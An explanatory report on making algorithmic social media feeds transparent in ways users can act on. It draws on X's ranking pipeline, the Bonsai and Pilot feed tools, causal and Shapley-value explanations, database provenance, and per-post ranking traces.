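# Actionable transparency in algorithmic feeds: tracing posts to preferences and previewing changes

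## How a feed picks posts, and when an explanation lets users change it

A social media feed is the list of posts an app shows a user, in an order that software usually works out for each person. Most users see only the result. When a post annoys or puzzles them, they can scroll past it, press a button such as "show less like this", or change how they behave and hope the feed changes too. A feed meets the standard of actionable transparency when its explanations identify something the user can change, and changing it has the effect they imply.

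Whether an explanation can meet that standard depends a good deal on how the feed arrives at its posts.

### From sources to a ranked list

The big platforms' feeds work in broadly similar ways, though the details differ. A comparison of five of them from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University divides the process into selecting an inventory of posts, ranking those posts and assembling the final feed.

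The software first collects posts from *sources*. A source can be an account the user follows, a list, a search, another feed, or a model that finds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. These posts form the *candidate pool*, which can hold hundreds to hundreds of thousands of posts. *Filters* remove posts that match a rule. The *ranker* then gives each remaining post a score and sorts the posts by score.

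X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so its steps are unusually easy to follow. In the version that X (2026) documents, one source supplies recent posts from followed accounts, and another searches the whole network for posts that fit the user's past engagement. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts by blocked or muted authors and posts containing muted keywords. A model then estimates, for each surviving post, the probability that this user will take each of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. The score is a weighted sum:

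score = Σ weight × P(action)

Blocking and reporting carry negative weights. With invented weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −100 for a report, a post with a 20% chance of a like, 3% of a reply and 0.1% of a report scores 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.4. The software then lowers the scores of posts from repeated authors, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, selects the highest-scoring posts and runs a final check for spam, violence and deleted posts.

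X sets the weights in that sum. A feed can also let users set their own weights for a topic, a word or an author. A *weight* here is a number that moves matching posts up or down without removing any, whereas a filter includes or excludes them. Users who scroll far enough to see a low-ranked post can ask for an explanation of its position, but they cannot ask about a post that a filter removed, because nothing on the screen shows that it existed.

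### Stated and inferred preferences

A *stated preference* is one the user gives the feed directly, as a rule, a weight, or a sentence such as "fewer posts about football". An *inferred preference* is one the system derives from behaviour such as likes and watch time.

Large platforms rely mainly on inferred preferences to pick posts, largely because users' behaviour gives them far more to learn from than any rules users would write. Narayanan (2023), in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, calls the behavioural record the fuel of the recommendation engine, and estimates that someone who watches TikTok for an hour a day over four years leaves records on more than half a million videos.

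On X, stated preferences mostly act before and after scoring. Following an account adds a source of posts, and muting a word adds a filter. The scoring itself uses engagement history, and X writes that it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature from the system. A user who taps "not interested" presumably means it as an instruction, but the tap is also one of the fifteen actions whose probability the model estimates, alongside likes and clicks. Explaining why such a model ranked a post highly means describing conclusions about the user that the user never stated and may not recognise.

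### What makes transparency actionable

The definition sets two conditions. First, the explanation must name something the user can change. "People in your region liked this" may be true, but it gives the user nothing practical to change. Second, changing it must affect which posts appear. If a user deletes "cycling" from her interests and the cycling posts keep coming, the explanation was misleading, however plausible it sounded.

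*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026), a study of a feed-building tool, proposed three functions that would make transparency actionable. *Tracing* links a post back to the preferences that surfaced it. *Previewing* shows how another filter or weight would change the feed, before the user commits to it. A *per-item explanation*, attached to a post, states why it appeared. Tracing and per-item explanation overlap in practice. The *trace* is the whole record of where a post came from and which rules and scores determined whether it was shown, and the per-item explanation is the line or two of that record that a user will actually read.

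All of this differs from publishing how an algorithm works in general. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, worked backwards through some 615,000 lines that X had released by September 2025, an earlier codebase than the 2026 rewrite. They could trace much of the path of a reply from a paying, "verified" user to someone who does not follow that user. The reply enters through a component that merges about 35 sources into a pool of roughly 1,700 candidates, and it must be less than 48 hours old. A model predicts fifteen kinds of engagement with it. If X uses the defaults in the code, two factors of 0.75 then cut its score to 0.5625 of the original, one because it is a reply and one because the recipient does not follow its author. Bekavac and Mayer could not compute the score itself, because the ranking model is missing from the release and all thirty ranking weights appear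 in the code as 0.0, with the real values set elsewhere. They counted thirteen such dead ends.

Filling all thirteen would greatly help auditors and regulators, but it would not tell a user why she saw a particular post, since that depends on her own history and on which other posts were available. It would also give her nothing to adjust. Narayanan similarly notes that platform engineers discuss their algorithms quite freely at conferences, but that the details that interest engineers are subtly different from those that matter to users.

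Controls without explanation also fail. Participants in the Bonsai study had many complaints about the controls they already had. One had repeatedly told Twitter to show less of something and seen no less of it. Another said the same of Bluesky, the open social network on which the study took place. A third had muted about 30 keywords there to keep politics out and still saw political posts. Those controls may have had some effect. The mutes, for example, could have hidden posts that used the keywords while missing other political posts. But the users couldn't find out what the controls had done, so they had no way to choose a better one.

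Much of this was earlier called *scrutability*, the property that lets a user inspect and correct what a system holds about her. Kay (2001), in *Scrutability for Personalised Interfaces*, imagined the reader of a personalised newspaper asking why it had picked a story, and thought the strongest reason for answering was that users should be able to feel in control. Radlinski and colleagues (2022), in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation*, apply the idea to written profiles, asking how far the text lets a user understand her recommendations and correct or update the profile. A user can understand an explanation and still be unable to change the profile behind it. Czarkowski and Kay (2003), in *How to give the user a sense of control over the personalization of AH?*, built a tutoring system in which each page had a link to the profile answers that had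 shaped it, with included text in green and excluded text in red. Three of five test users needed help to find the link. One of those three came to understand the explanation but could not work out how to reach the profile and change it.

### Bonsai: a feed built from what people ask for

Bonsai starts only from a user's stated preferences. She describes the feed she wants in ordinary language, and the software turns her description into a configuration she can edit. El Malki and colleagues divide this process into four stages.

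In *planning*, a language model reads the description and proposes sources and preferences. It generates five to eight single-word search terms and looks them up in a database of 1,277 existing feeds, 205 "starter packs" (curated sets of accounts) and 300 lists. The user accepts, edits or deletes the suggestions and grades each preference as "strongly prefer", "prefer", "show less often" or "never show".

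*Sourcing* fetches the posts. On the first run Bonsai takes up to 100 posts per source from the past 96 hours, and after that it looks for new ones every half hour.

In *curating*, a language model compares each post with the user's preferences and scores its relevance from 0 to 10. The study used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer models have long since surpassed. A score of 8 to 10 means the post is on a topic the user strongly prefers, 5 to 7 a topic they prefer, 3 to 4 a topic they never mentioned, and 1 to 2 a topic they want to see less often. The feed leaves out posts that score 0.

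*Ranking* combines relevance, recency and popularity, where popularity is likes plus three times reposts plus twice replies. The user picks one of four presets, "Focused", "Fresh", "Balanced" or "Trending", each of which sets the weights for the three measures. Bonsai then applies a weighted Borda count, which uses positions rather than raw scores. It ranks the posts separately on each measure, multiplies each position by that measure's weight, adds up the results and puts the post with the lowest total first.

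An example with invented weights shows how hard the outcome is to guess. Relevance has a weight of 0.6, and recency and popularity have 0.2 each. Post A comes 2nd for relevance, 10th for recency and 40th for popularity, for a total of 1.2 + 2 + 8 = 11.2. Post B comes 9th, 3rd and 5th, for a total of 5.4 + 0.6 + 1 = 7. The lower total ranks higher, so B beats A despite being less relevant, even though relevance has three times the weight of either other factor. If the weights change to 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the order flips, with 6.6 for A and 8 for B. A preset's label could not convey this, which is why a preview is useful.

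The scoring prompt, which El Malki and colleagues print in an appendix, gives the model all the preferences together and tells it to answer only "no", or "yes" with a number, so the model doesn't report which preferences a post matched. The prompt also tells the model to include neutral posts liberally for variety, with a score of 3 when in doubt. A post can therefore reach the feed without matching any preference, and a truthful trace would have to show that. Finally, the prompt asks the model to filter out "show less often" topics unless a post is particularly relevant or good. This makes the setting work almost like a filter, though users who pick it probably expect it to lower a post's score only slightly.

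### What fifteen people made of it

The field study ran from 29 July to 29 August 2025. Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai for 6 to 25 days, with a median of 11. El Malki and colleagues interviewed each participant twice, once while the participant built a first feed and thought aloud, and again at the end. The participants built 36 feeds and manually regenerated them 103 times. Seven annotators each rated 60 posts against the users' instructions. They judged 70% of the posts relevant or better, 16% irrelevant, and 7% posts that Bonsai should have excluded.

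People liked being able to separate what they wanted from how they behaved. One participant enjoyed liking and replying without wondering how that would affect future posts. Another, an academic, admitted to following certain colleagues because not following them would look bad, so even a follow doesn't reliably show what someone wants to read. But stating preferences takes effort, and one participant said, "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control." Four participants worked hard to refine their feeds and thought it was worth it, five settled early for a feed that was good enough, and six found that their first feed fell short and either gave up on it or built a different one.

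The interviews gave mixed results on transparency. Participants could describe the overall process well, from first description to sources, preferences and ranking. Many said they could connect what they saw with what they had asked for, and one could "backtrace most" of it. El Malki and colleagues give no count for "many". A general sense of fit is also a weak test of transparency, because someone who asked for machine learning and sees a post about it will feel that the system makes sense, regardless of why the feed selected that post.

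One participant complained of "not knowing where the posts come from". Another could infer which instruction led to a particular post but wanted the system to state it. The source should be easier to show, because the software fetched each post from a known place and only had to keep the label. The instruction is harder to show because the model returns only a number. A newer model would no doubt score posts better, but with the same prompt it would still return a number without reasons.

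Participants who did not know what caused a problem could not choose a fix. The participant who could not tell where posts came from looked at the list of searches feeding the feed and asked, "Does this search work well? Or should I remove them?" Another wanted to see the number of posts at each step, such as 3,000 found and 2,000 kept, to work out what had gone missing. In the worst case, a participant asked for local people and for accounts that their contacts followed. Bonsai had no location data and no way to suggest accounts through the user's network, but it kept offering suggestions as if it did. The participant eventually gave up on that feed and built one about zines and print media.

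El Malki and colleagues conclude from this that transparency has to show how users' choices influence the resulting feed, as well as list the settings. They propose tracing, previewing and per-item explanation as examples, and suggest that a user might hover over a post, see the preference behind it and adjust that preference on the spot. Bonsai had none of these three features, so the interviews are evidence of a need but don't test whether any of the features would meet it.

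All but one of the participants were academics, and at least one worked on language models. If people like that could not tell which source had supplied a post, most users would be unlikely to do better. But the requests for open-source code and step-by-step post counts may reflect what researchers want more than what people who just want less football want. Some of the proposal already exists in working form. *Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) describes a Bluesky feed tool that ranks posts by explicit preferences under fixed rules and shows how those rules produced the result for each post.

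## Deciding what counts as the reason a post appeared

"You're seeing this because you asked for climate posts" can mean at least four things: the post matched the user's climate rule, the rule raised the post's score, the rule was enough on its own to put the post in the feed, or the post would not have appeared without the rule. A user who deletes the rule to get rid of the post is relying on the fourth meaning. If the software checked only the first, she may still see the post after deleting the rule.

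### Five posts and three rules

Pilot's scoring formula is short enough to test these claims by hand. Goyal and colleagues give each post a priority:

priority = −g × ln(2 + age in hours) + sum of the weights of the rules it matches

The number g sets how fast posts sink as they age. In Pilot, g can be 2.8 ("Fresh first"), 1.8 ("Balanced") or 0.5 ("Timeless"). In an invented example, a feed on the Balanced setting has room for three of five candidate posts. Its user has three rules: climate +2, a favourite author +1, and politics −2.

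| Post | Age | Rules matched | Points from age | Points from rules | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 h | climate, author | −2.50 | +3 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.5 h | none | −1.65 | 0 | −1.65 |
| C | 10 h | climate | −4.47 | +2 | −2.47 |
| E | 6 h | author | −3.74 | +1 | −2.74 |
| D | 1 h | politics | −1.98 | −2 | −3.98 |

The feed shows A, B and C. We can find out what the rules contributed by deleting them in every combination and ranking all five posts again each time.

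| Rules deleted | Feed, in order |
|---|---|
| none | A, B, C |
| climate | A, B, E |
| author | A, B, C |
| politics | A, B, D |
| climate and author | B, A, E |
| climate and politics | A, B, D |
| author and politics | A, B, D |
| all three | B, D, A |

C's appearance depends on both the climate rule and the politics rule. C doesn't match the politics rule, but that rule lowers D's ranking. An explanation that listed only the rules C matched would therefore omit the politics rule, which is just as necessary as the climate rule.

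Post A matched two of the user's rules and gained three points from them, but if she deleted all her rules, it would only change position in the feed. So although A matched her request for climate posts, it is false to say that it appeared "because you asked for climate posts."

B matched no rule, yet it appears in all eight versions because it is half an hour old and too few posts scored higher. The user can still remove it by choosing the Timeless setting, which penalizes age much less and changes the feed to A, C, E. A per-item explanation for B should therefore point to the recency setting, which a system that reports only matched rules would never mention.

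### Checking each claim

The easiest claim to check is that a post matched a rule, since the software only has to compare the two. In Pilot, checking whether the rule raised the post's score is nearly as easy. A match doesn't always raise the score, because an inclusion filter lets a matching post through without adding points. A rule that matches by inferred topic rather than exact word adds less than its full weight when the match is weak.

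Whether a rule is enough to make a post appear is harder to decide, because it depends on which other rules are on. With only the climate rule on, A appears but C does not, because nothing holds D back. A also appears with no rules on, so telling the user that the climate rule is enough for A would be true but uninformative.

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) defines the sufficiency of a factor as the probability of the outcome when the factor is present, and its necessity as the probability that the factor is present when the outcome occurs. If the eight versions of the feed are equally likely, the climate rule's sufficiency for C is ½, because C appears in two of the four versions with that rule on, and its necessity is 1. For A, the rule's sufficiency is 1 and its necessity is ½. The climate and politics rules together score 1 on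 both measures for C, so the pair is the best short explanation of why C appears.

Testing the fourth claim requires recomputing the ranking with both rules deleted for every post, because the user cannot delete them for A alone. C and E then lose points too, and A comes second. If only A lost its two matches, it would fall to third.

Deletion tests are known to miss causes when each of several is enough to produce the outcome. A ranks first because of its climate and author rules, but it stays first if either one is deleted, so deleting one rule at a time would suggest that neither matters. In *Responsibility and blame*, Chockler and Halpern give a cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. In an 11–0 vote, no single voter decides the result, but after five others switch sides each remaining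 vote does, so every voter's responsibility is 1/6. For A's first place, the climate and author rules each get ½, because deleting one makes the other decisive. A user would probably find "either of these two rules is enough to keep this post first" easier to understand than the fraction.

### Why this post and not that one

People who ask why a post appeared often want to know why it appeared instead of another post. Watson and colleagues use the philosopher Peter Lipton's terms "fact and foil" for this contrast, where the foil is what the person expected instead. In their example, a loan applicant probably cares less about why her credit score is exactly what it is than about why it is below 700.

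Which rules belong in the answer depends on the choice of foil. C leads E by 0.27 points because C's rule is worth one point more than E's, which outweighs the 0.73 points E gains from being four hours newer. D's age gives it a lead of 2.50 points over C, but the climate and politics rules together move the gap by four points in C's favour. Either rule alone would leave D ahead. The favourite author matters only in the comparison with E.

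### Why a post is missing

A user may also want to know why a post she expected never appeared. Database researchers call this a why-not question. *The Importance of Parameters in Database Queries* (2024) describes a standard kind of answer, which is a set of filters that together excluded the record and whose removal would bring it back. There can be many such sets.

Deleting the politics rule brings D back. E is harder to explain, because no filter removed it and it matched a rule in its favour. Deleting the climate rule is the only single deletion that would bring it back, but a user who wants to see more of her favourite author is unlikely to want that. Raising the author's weight from 1 to 1.3 also works, lifting E to −2.44, just above C. A why-not answer that considers only deletions would miss this better fix.

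*The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers* (2010) mentions another approach, in which software rewrites the query to return the missing record along with everything it returned before. A feed with three places can't do that, because adding E pushes out another post. An honest answer would include the fact that the user is giving up C.

Some posts are missing for reasons unrelated to the user's rules. Pilot's second version draws on at most five sources, keeps up to 2,000 posts with no more than 600 from any one source, and drops posts tagged only in languages other than English. The user's rules are never applied to posts excluded at this stage, so advice about weights would not help her.

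### Where, why and how: provenance in databases

Database researchers have studied a closely related problem for decades: how to determine which stored records produced a given row in a query's answer, and how they produced it. They call this information *data provenance*. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguished *where-provenance*, the location a piece of data came from, from *why-provenance*, the source data that influenced its presence in the answer. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) added *how-provenance*, which records how the inputs combined.

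In a feed, where-provenance is the source that supplied the post. Three of the seven people in Pilot's first study at times could not tell which source a post came from. One of them saw a post in a language they couldn't read, guessed which source was responsible and removed that source, but nothing changed and they moved on. Two sources can also supply the same post. If the software discards the duplicate along with its label, the user may remove the one source they can see and find that the post is still there.

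Why-provenance deals with this kind of overlap. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) explains it using *witnesses*, where a witness is a set of records sufficient to put a given row in the answer. One example query finds travel agencies that offer boat tours. BayTours is in the answer because of its own entry and either of two boat tours it sells, so it has two witnesses and neither tour is necessary. Pilot's inclusion filters work the same way, because a post stays if it matches any one of them. If the user had written "climate" and her favourite author as inclusion filters instead of weights, A would have had two witnesses, and deleting one filter would not have removed the post.

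Cheney and colleagues also show that witnesses can depend on how the query is written. Two queries that always return the same rows may have different sets of witnesses, some of which include unnecessary records. The minimal witnesses, those from which no record can be removed, are the same for both. This is a good reason for a feed to show users minimal sets, since otherwise an engineer who rewrote the code could change the explanations even if the posts stayed the same.

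How-provenance turns the record into algebra. Plus means "or" and times means "and". Suppose that a search *s* and a list *l* both supply post A, and that inclusion filters *c* (climate) and *u* (the author) both admit it. The expression is

(s + l) × (c + u)

Deleting the search means setting *s* to zero, which leaves l × (c + u), so the post still appears. If *l* is also zero, the whole expression is zero and the post disappears. Green and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of queries, substituting values into the expression gives the same result as rerunning the query on the changed data. They also show that a plain list of contributors leaves out information needed to predict the effect of a deletion. In one of their examples, two rows depend on the same records, *r* and *s*, but one has the expression 2r² + rs and the other 2s² + rs. Removing *r* therefore eliminates the first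 row but not the second.

The proof does not extend to feeds because it covers only *positive* queries, which never subtract. Adding a record to the input of such a query can never remove a row from the answer. Feeds violate that condition in two ways. Exclusion filters remove posts outright, and because places are limited, any new post can push another out, as D does to C when the user deletes the politics rule. *Provenance Analysis for Logic and Games* (2019) describes the restriction to positive queries as a main limitation of the approach. *On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference* (2011) sets out equivalences between queries that any extension of the algebra to subtraction ought to preserve, then shows that no extension can preserve them in every case.

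For someone building a feed, this matters less than it might seem. The algebra can explain how a post got into the candidate pool and past the inclusion filters. To see how a rule affected which posts won places in the feed, the software can rank the posts again without that rule. Pilot makes this easy because the same pool, settings and time always produce the same order.

Provenance in any of these forms is a stronger claim than a plausible connection. *FAIRY* (Ghazimatin, Saha Roy and Weikum, 2019) searches for chains that link a user's actions to a post in her feed. In one example, Alice sees a post about making bombs. She is friends with Bob, Bob is friends with Charlie, Charlie follows Chemistry, and the post is tagged Chemistry. Ghazimatin and colleagues distinguish such chains from an item's "true provenance" and offer them as relationships that users could find plausible. The chain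 may well help Alice make sense of the post, but it gives her no reason to think that unfriending Bob would have kept the post out of her feed.

### Sharing credit among the rules

When several rules matter, it is tempting to give each a share of the credit. The usual method is the *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games. Switch the rules on one at a time, note how much each adds when its turn comes, and average over every possible order. Written out for rule *i* among *n* rules, with v(S) the outcome when only the rules in the set S are on, the value is

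φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out *i*.

For C's presence in the feed, let v be 1 if C appears and 0 if it doesn't. The three rules can be switched on in six orders. C appears once the politics and climate rules are both on, which happens when climate is switched on in three of the orders and when politics is switched on in the other three. These two rules therefore get ½ each, and the author rule gets 0. The same calculation gives quite different answers for a post's score, its position and its presence.

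| Credit for | Climate | Author | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| A's rise from third place to first | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| A's presence in the feed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C's score | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| C's presence in the feed | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| E's presence in the feed | −1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The climate rule contributed twice as much to post A's score as the author rule. The two rules contributed equally to A's position in the feed, and the politics rule also contributed, even though A doesn't match it. None of the three rules affected whether A appeared at all.

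In *ShaRP*, Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) found the same disagreement between scores and ranks elsewhere. One of their examples ranks eight college applicants on grades, test results and an essay, weighted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Ranking on the essay alone gives the same top four in the same order, so the essay separates them from the rest despite having the lowest weight. Raising one applicant's essay mark from 4 to 5 increases her score but doesn't change her rank.

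A designer who attributes a post's position to weights must also decide what to compare those weights with. Standke, Tziavelis and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Parameters in Ranking Functions*, measure a weight's importance against a set of other values it might have taken. Their example ranks four rows using two weights, each of which is 1 but could have been 2. Measured by how many pairs of rows would swap places, both weights score ¾. Measured by the position of the fourth row, the first scores ⅜ and the second −9/8, because that row would have come first if the second weight alone had been 2. Exact calculation takes eight rankings for a user with three rules and about a million for one with twenty. It can become intractable as the number of weights grows, but random sampling gives a good approximation.

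Computing Shapley values is a smaller problem than interpreting them. A user who reads that the climate rule has half the credit for post C might reasonably expect deleting the rule to have only a partial effect on C, but deleting it removes C entirely. Watson and colleagues point out that a Shapley value averages over all combinations of factors, so it only summarises the information that a list of the necessary and sufficient ones gives directly.

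The E row shows another gap, since the author rule gets no credit even though raising its weight to 1.3 is the mildest way to bring E in. The calculation only switched that rule on or off at its current weight, so it couldn't show the effect of raising the weight. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves more generally that, for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, Shapley values can give credit to features with no bearing on a prediction and none to features that affect it.

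*Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020) raises the further objection that the version of the score common in machine learning has no grounding in causality. This objection seems weaker for a feed like Pilot, where every step in the average is a real ranking with rules switched on or off. It is stronger for learned models, where the relevant causes may be thousands of past likes and nobody can list the rules.

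### Which claim suits which action

The right explanation for why a post appeared depends on what the user is about to do. If she suspects that a rule is matching the wrong posts, she needs to see which word triggered the match. For example, if a post about the "political climate" earned two points for "climate", that word is all she needs to know to write a narrower rule.

When changing a weight, it helps to know how many points each rule added and the gap to the nearest competing post. E trails C by 0.27, so she can see that a small increase for the author will swap them. Without the gap, she would have to guess, as two participants in Pilot's first study did when they found it hard to judge how far to move a weight.

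Before deleting a rule, she needs to see the result of the deletion test for the whole feed. The explanation for post C could read "without your climate rule, this post would be replaced by E", and the one for post A could read "this post would still be here". For a post that no rule surfaced, like B, the explanation should name the post's source or the recency setting.

Sufficiency suits a user who wants a guarantee, such as someone who adds a favourite author so as never to miss a post. She needs to know whether her rule is enough to include that author's posts regardless of what they compete with. In this feed it isn't, because E is by that author and was left out. She needs a larger weight or a reserved place, and the feed should show her this when she writes the rule.

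When a user asks about a missing post, the answer should identify the stage where it dropped out, the mildest change that would bring it back, and the post it would displace. Shapley values are most useful to someone with forty old rules who wants to know which ones still have much effect across the whole feed. She can use them to decide which rules to examine first, but she should run the deletion test before removing any.

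## Recording the reasons while the feed is built

The checks in the previous section require a record of which rules a post matched, how many points each rule added and which other posts were candidates. A ranker doesn't need this information after it has ordered the posts, so the information is lost unless somebody saves it. The easiest time to save it is while the ranking code is running. Pilot's second version does this, and Goyal and colleagues document the design in enough detail for another builder to copy it.

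### How Pilot builds the pool and the traces

Pilot's first version started from scratch each time the app requested posts. It fetched up to 100 at a time from each source and filtered them until it had a batch of 500 to sort. Bluesky lets software read a source only in sequence, so the order was correct within a batch but not from one batch to the next. A post at the top of the second batch could have a higher score than most of the posts above it, and a breakdown of its score would not have explained its position.

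The second version separates the slow work from the fast work. The server fetches up to five sources in parallel and takes posts from each in turn, so that one busy source can't fill the pool. It removes duplicates by comparing the posts' addresses and keeps at most 2,000 posts. It then labels each post with likely keywords, whether it contains media, and topic tags generated by a language model. The server stores the pool for two hours and can add new posts as they arrive.

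Everything after that is a calculation on the stored pool. The code applies the exclusion filters, then the inclusion filters, and sorts the remaining posts. In priority mode, it sorts them by the age-and-weights formula from the previous section. The result depends only on the pool, the user's active rules, the sorting settings and the time. When a user changes a rule, the server repeats this calculation without fetching or tagging anything again.

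During the same pass, the code writes a trace for every candidate, including the ones it removes. Each trace contains the post's source, the inclusion and exclusion rules it matched, the points from each weight and from age, the final score, and whether the feed showed or hid the post. Here are four invented traces for a user on the Balanced setting. She gives climate a weight of +2 and a favourite author +1, and she excludes the words "GPT" and "crypto".

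| Post | Source | Rules matched | Points from rules | Points from age | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Following | climate | +2 | −2.50 | −0.50 | shown |
| 2 | science list | climate, "GPT" | +2 | −3.50 | −1.50 | hidden |
| 3 | science list | none | 0 | −1.98 | −1.98 | shown |
| 4 | Following | "GPT", "crypto" | 0 | −4.14 | −4.14 | hidden |

Pilot's interface uses such traces in several places. The explanation on post 1 puts its row into words. The post came from the Following feed, gained two points for climate and lost 2.50 for age. The marker for hidden post 2 uses the "GPT" match in the second row. The statistics beside each rule come from reading down the table. The "GPT" filter matched two posts, the climate weight matched two (one of which never appeared), and the author weight matched none, which might mean she mistyped the name.

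Match counts can overstate a filter's effect. The "GPT" filter matched two hidden posts, but deleting it would bring back only post 2, because "crypto" also excludes post 4. Deleting "crypto" would bring back nothing. The software can work this out only if it checks every filter against every post. Code that stops at the first matching filter would run faster and produce the same feed, but its traces would list only that filter.

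With complete traces, the deletion test also takes little computation. To test a weight, the software subtracts its points and sorts again. To test the "GPT" filter, it puts post 2 back with its score of −1.50, which places it second. The test needs scores for hidden posts and traces for competing posts, not only for the post the user asked about. In the previous section's example, the politics rule kept D below C, but C's own trace would not include that rule.

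### Why the trace matches the feed

Goyal and colleagues point out that because one pass produces both the feed and the traces, the explanation and the outcome cannot come from different decision paths. If a bug counts a weight twice, the post will rise too far, but its trace will contain the doubled points, and a user or engineer who reads it may spot the mistake.

An explanation put together after the feed is built can be wrong even when the ranker is working perfectly, because separate code has to infer the reason from the post, the user's profile and a general description of the ranker. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) ran automated accounts on TikTok and compared the reasons it gave with what the accounts had done. One account that had never commented received the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of its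 recommended videos. An outside audit can't establish whether TikTok's software guessed the reason or attached a misleading label to a real signal. But an explanation based on a record of that account's comments could not have included this reason, because there were no comments to record.

Reading the ranker's source code is not a reliable substitute for a trace either. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's 2025 release still contained code from 2023 that the current pipeline never reaches, including 36 references to parameters. Anyone reconstructing a decision from that code could easily cite a setting that no longer does anything. A trace avoids this error because only code that runs can write to it.

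However, a trace matches only the feed built in the same pass. If a user edits two rules and then asks about a post already on her screen, a trace from a new pass will describe the new feed, not the one she is looking at. Each trace therefore needs to include the time of the pass and the version of the rules it used, and the post on the screen needs a link back to its trace.

Bluesky has a metadata field that could link a user's reaction to the recorded reasons for showing a post. Under the AT Protocol, the open standard on which Bluesky runs, a feed's server returns only a list of post addresses with some optional metadata, and another server fills in the text and authors, according to the protocol's *Custom Feeds* guide. One metadata field passes through to the app and may return to the feed with the user's reactions, according to pub.dev's *feedContext property* page. A builder could put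 a trace's identifier in that field, so that when a user taps "show less", the feed can look up why it showed the post. A random identifier is safer than the reasons themselves, because the field passes through servers that the builder doesn't run.

### Recording where each rule came from

A trace can show a user that her rule against art and design lowered a post in her feed, but that is little help if she doesn't remember making it. This is a risk when software turns taps into preferences. One participant in Pilot's second study pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the system inferred that they disliked art and design.

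Pilot keeps all of a feed's sources, filters and weights in one preference store, which the ranker reads directly. Each entry records its origin: a reaction to a post, a manual edit, or a language model's proposal that the user accepted. A user who finds the art-and-design entry and sees that it came from a reaction can guess that the system misinterpreted that reaction. Recording which post she reacted to would also help, since the post would probably remind her what she meant.

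The store also limits what the language model can do. A user can type a request in ordinary words, and the model turns it into at most eight proposed changes. The server discards malformed and duplicate proposals and keeps weights between −3 and +3. Nothing enters the store until the user accepts it. The model may still misunderstand the request, but the user can read the proposed rule and reject it. Once she accepts a rule, ordinary code applies it.

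Users can pause or edit an entry, or return the whole store to an earlier state. Goyal and colleagues still expect stores to need regular upkeep, because quick reactions pile up and old rules combine in ways nobody planned. They call this burden *preference debt*. Their suggestions include showing each entry's age and observed effect, flagging contradictions and letting temporary preferences expire. The traces already provide the observed effect, so most of this needs little more than a date on each entry.

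### Where the chain weakens

A trace can match the feed exactly and still be wrong about the post, because the ranking pass does not check the annotations it receives. Pilot's topic tags come from GPT-4o mini, a small, dated OpenAI model, which reads at most 600 characters of a post and assigns up to five tags. If it tags a joke about a kitchen "cabinet reshuffle" as politics, the trace will correctly record a match with the politics rule. Pilot displays the tags on each post, so users can notice such mistakes.

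Tagging failures are harder to notice. When tagging fails, the feed still shows the post without tags, which is sensible because the alternative is no feed. But a rule against the topic "politics" then can't match an untagged post about politics, and a trace that records only "no match" looks the same as it would for a post about gardening. The trace needs a separate value for "never tagged".

Matching by meaning adds a further judgement. If a user's term is identical to a tag, the two match. Otherwise Pilot converts both into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model arranges so that words with related meanings point in similar directions. It then applies two tests. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely the two directions agree, with 1 meaning that they are the same. The *z-score* measures how unusual that similarity is for this term among all the tags in the pool:

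z = (similarity − average similarity) / standard deviation

| Type of rule | Minimum cosine similarity | Minimum z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion filter or weight | 0.45 | 2.75 |
| Exclusion filter | 0.50 | 3.25 |

A match must pass both tests. Goyal and colleagues require a stronger match for exclusions because mistaken exclusions are harder for a user to catch. She will see if an inclusion rule for "cycling" also lets in posts about motorcycles, and can fix the rule, but she may never find out what an overly broad exclusion rule removed. Terms of fewer than four characters skip these tests and match only as text, because similarity scores were unreliable for short acronyms.

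The reasoning is sound, but the thresholds can produce odd results. Suppose a user's term is "politics", its similarity to the tags in the pool averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and one post has the tag "elections", with a similarity of 0.47. The z-score is 0.27 / 0.08, or about 3.4, which is high enough for a weight to apply, so a rule of −3 on politics lowers the post. An exclusion wouldn't remove it, because its similarity is below 0.50. If the user changes "less politics" to "no politics", the elections post rises, since the negative weight is gone and the exclusion misses it.

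The z-score also makes a match depend on the other posts. In a pool with many political tags, the average similarity might be 0.30 and the standard deviation 0.12. The same "elections" tag then has a z-score of only 1.4 and matches neither kind of rule. A rule against politics could therefore become less effective during an election week, when she most wants it. The trace has to record the similarity, the z-score and the threshold that applied, because the similarity alone would not explain why the same post and rule produced a different result.

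Duplicates cause the simpler problem described in the previous section. If a trace has room for only one source, it leaves out any other source of the same post. Merging the source labels when merging the posts fixes this and adds a few bytes.

A single relevance score is much harder to trace to individual preferences. In Bonsai, a builder could record a post's position for relevance, recency and popularity, along with the weight on each, which would exactly explain its place in the feed. But the relevance score combines all the preferences into one number, so the builder can't later calculate how much of a score of 6 came from "machine learning" and how much from "new research". The builder could delete one preference and ask for a new score, but a language model can return a different number even when nothing has changed.

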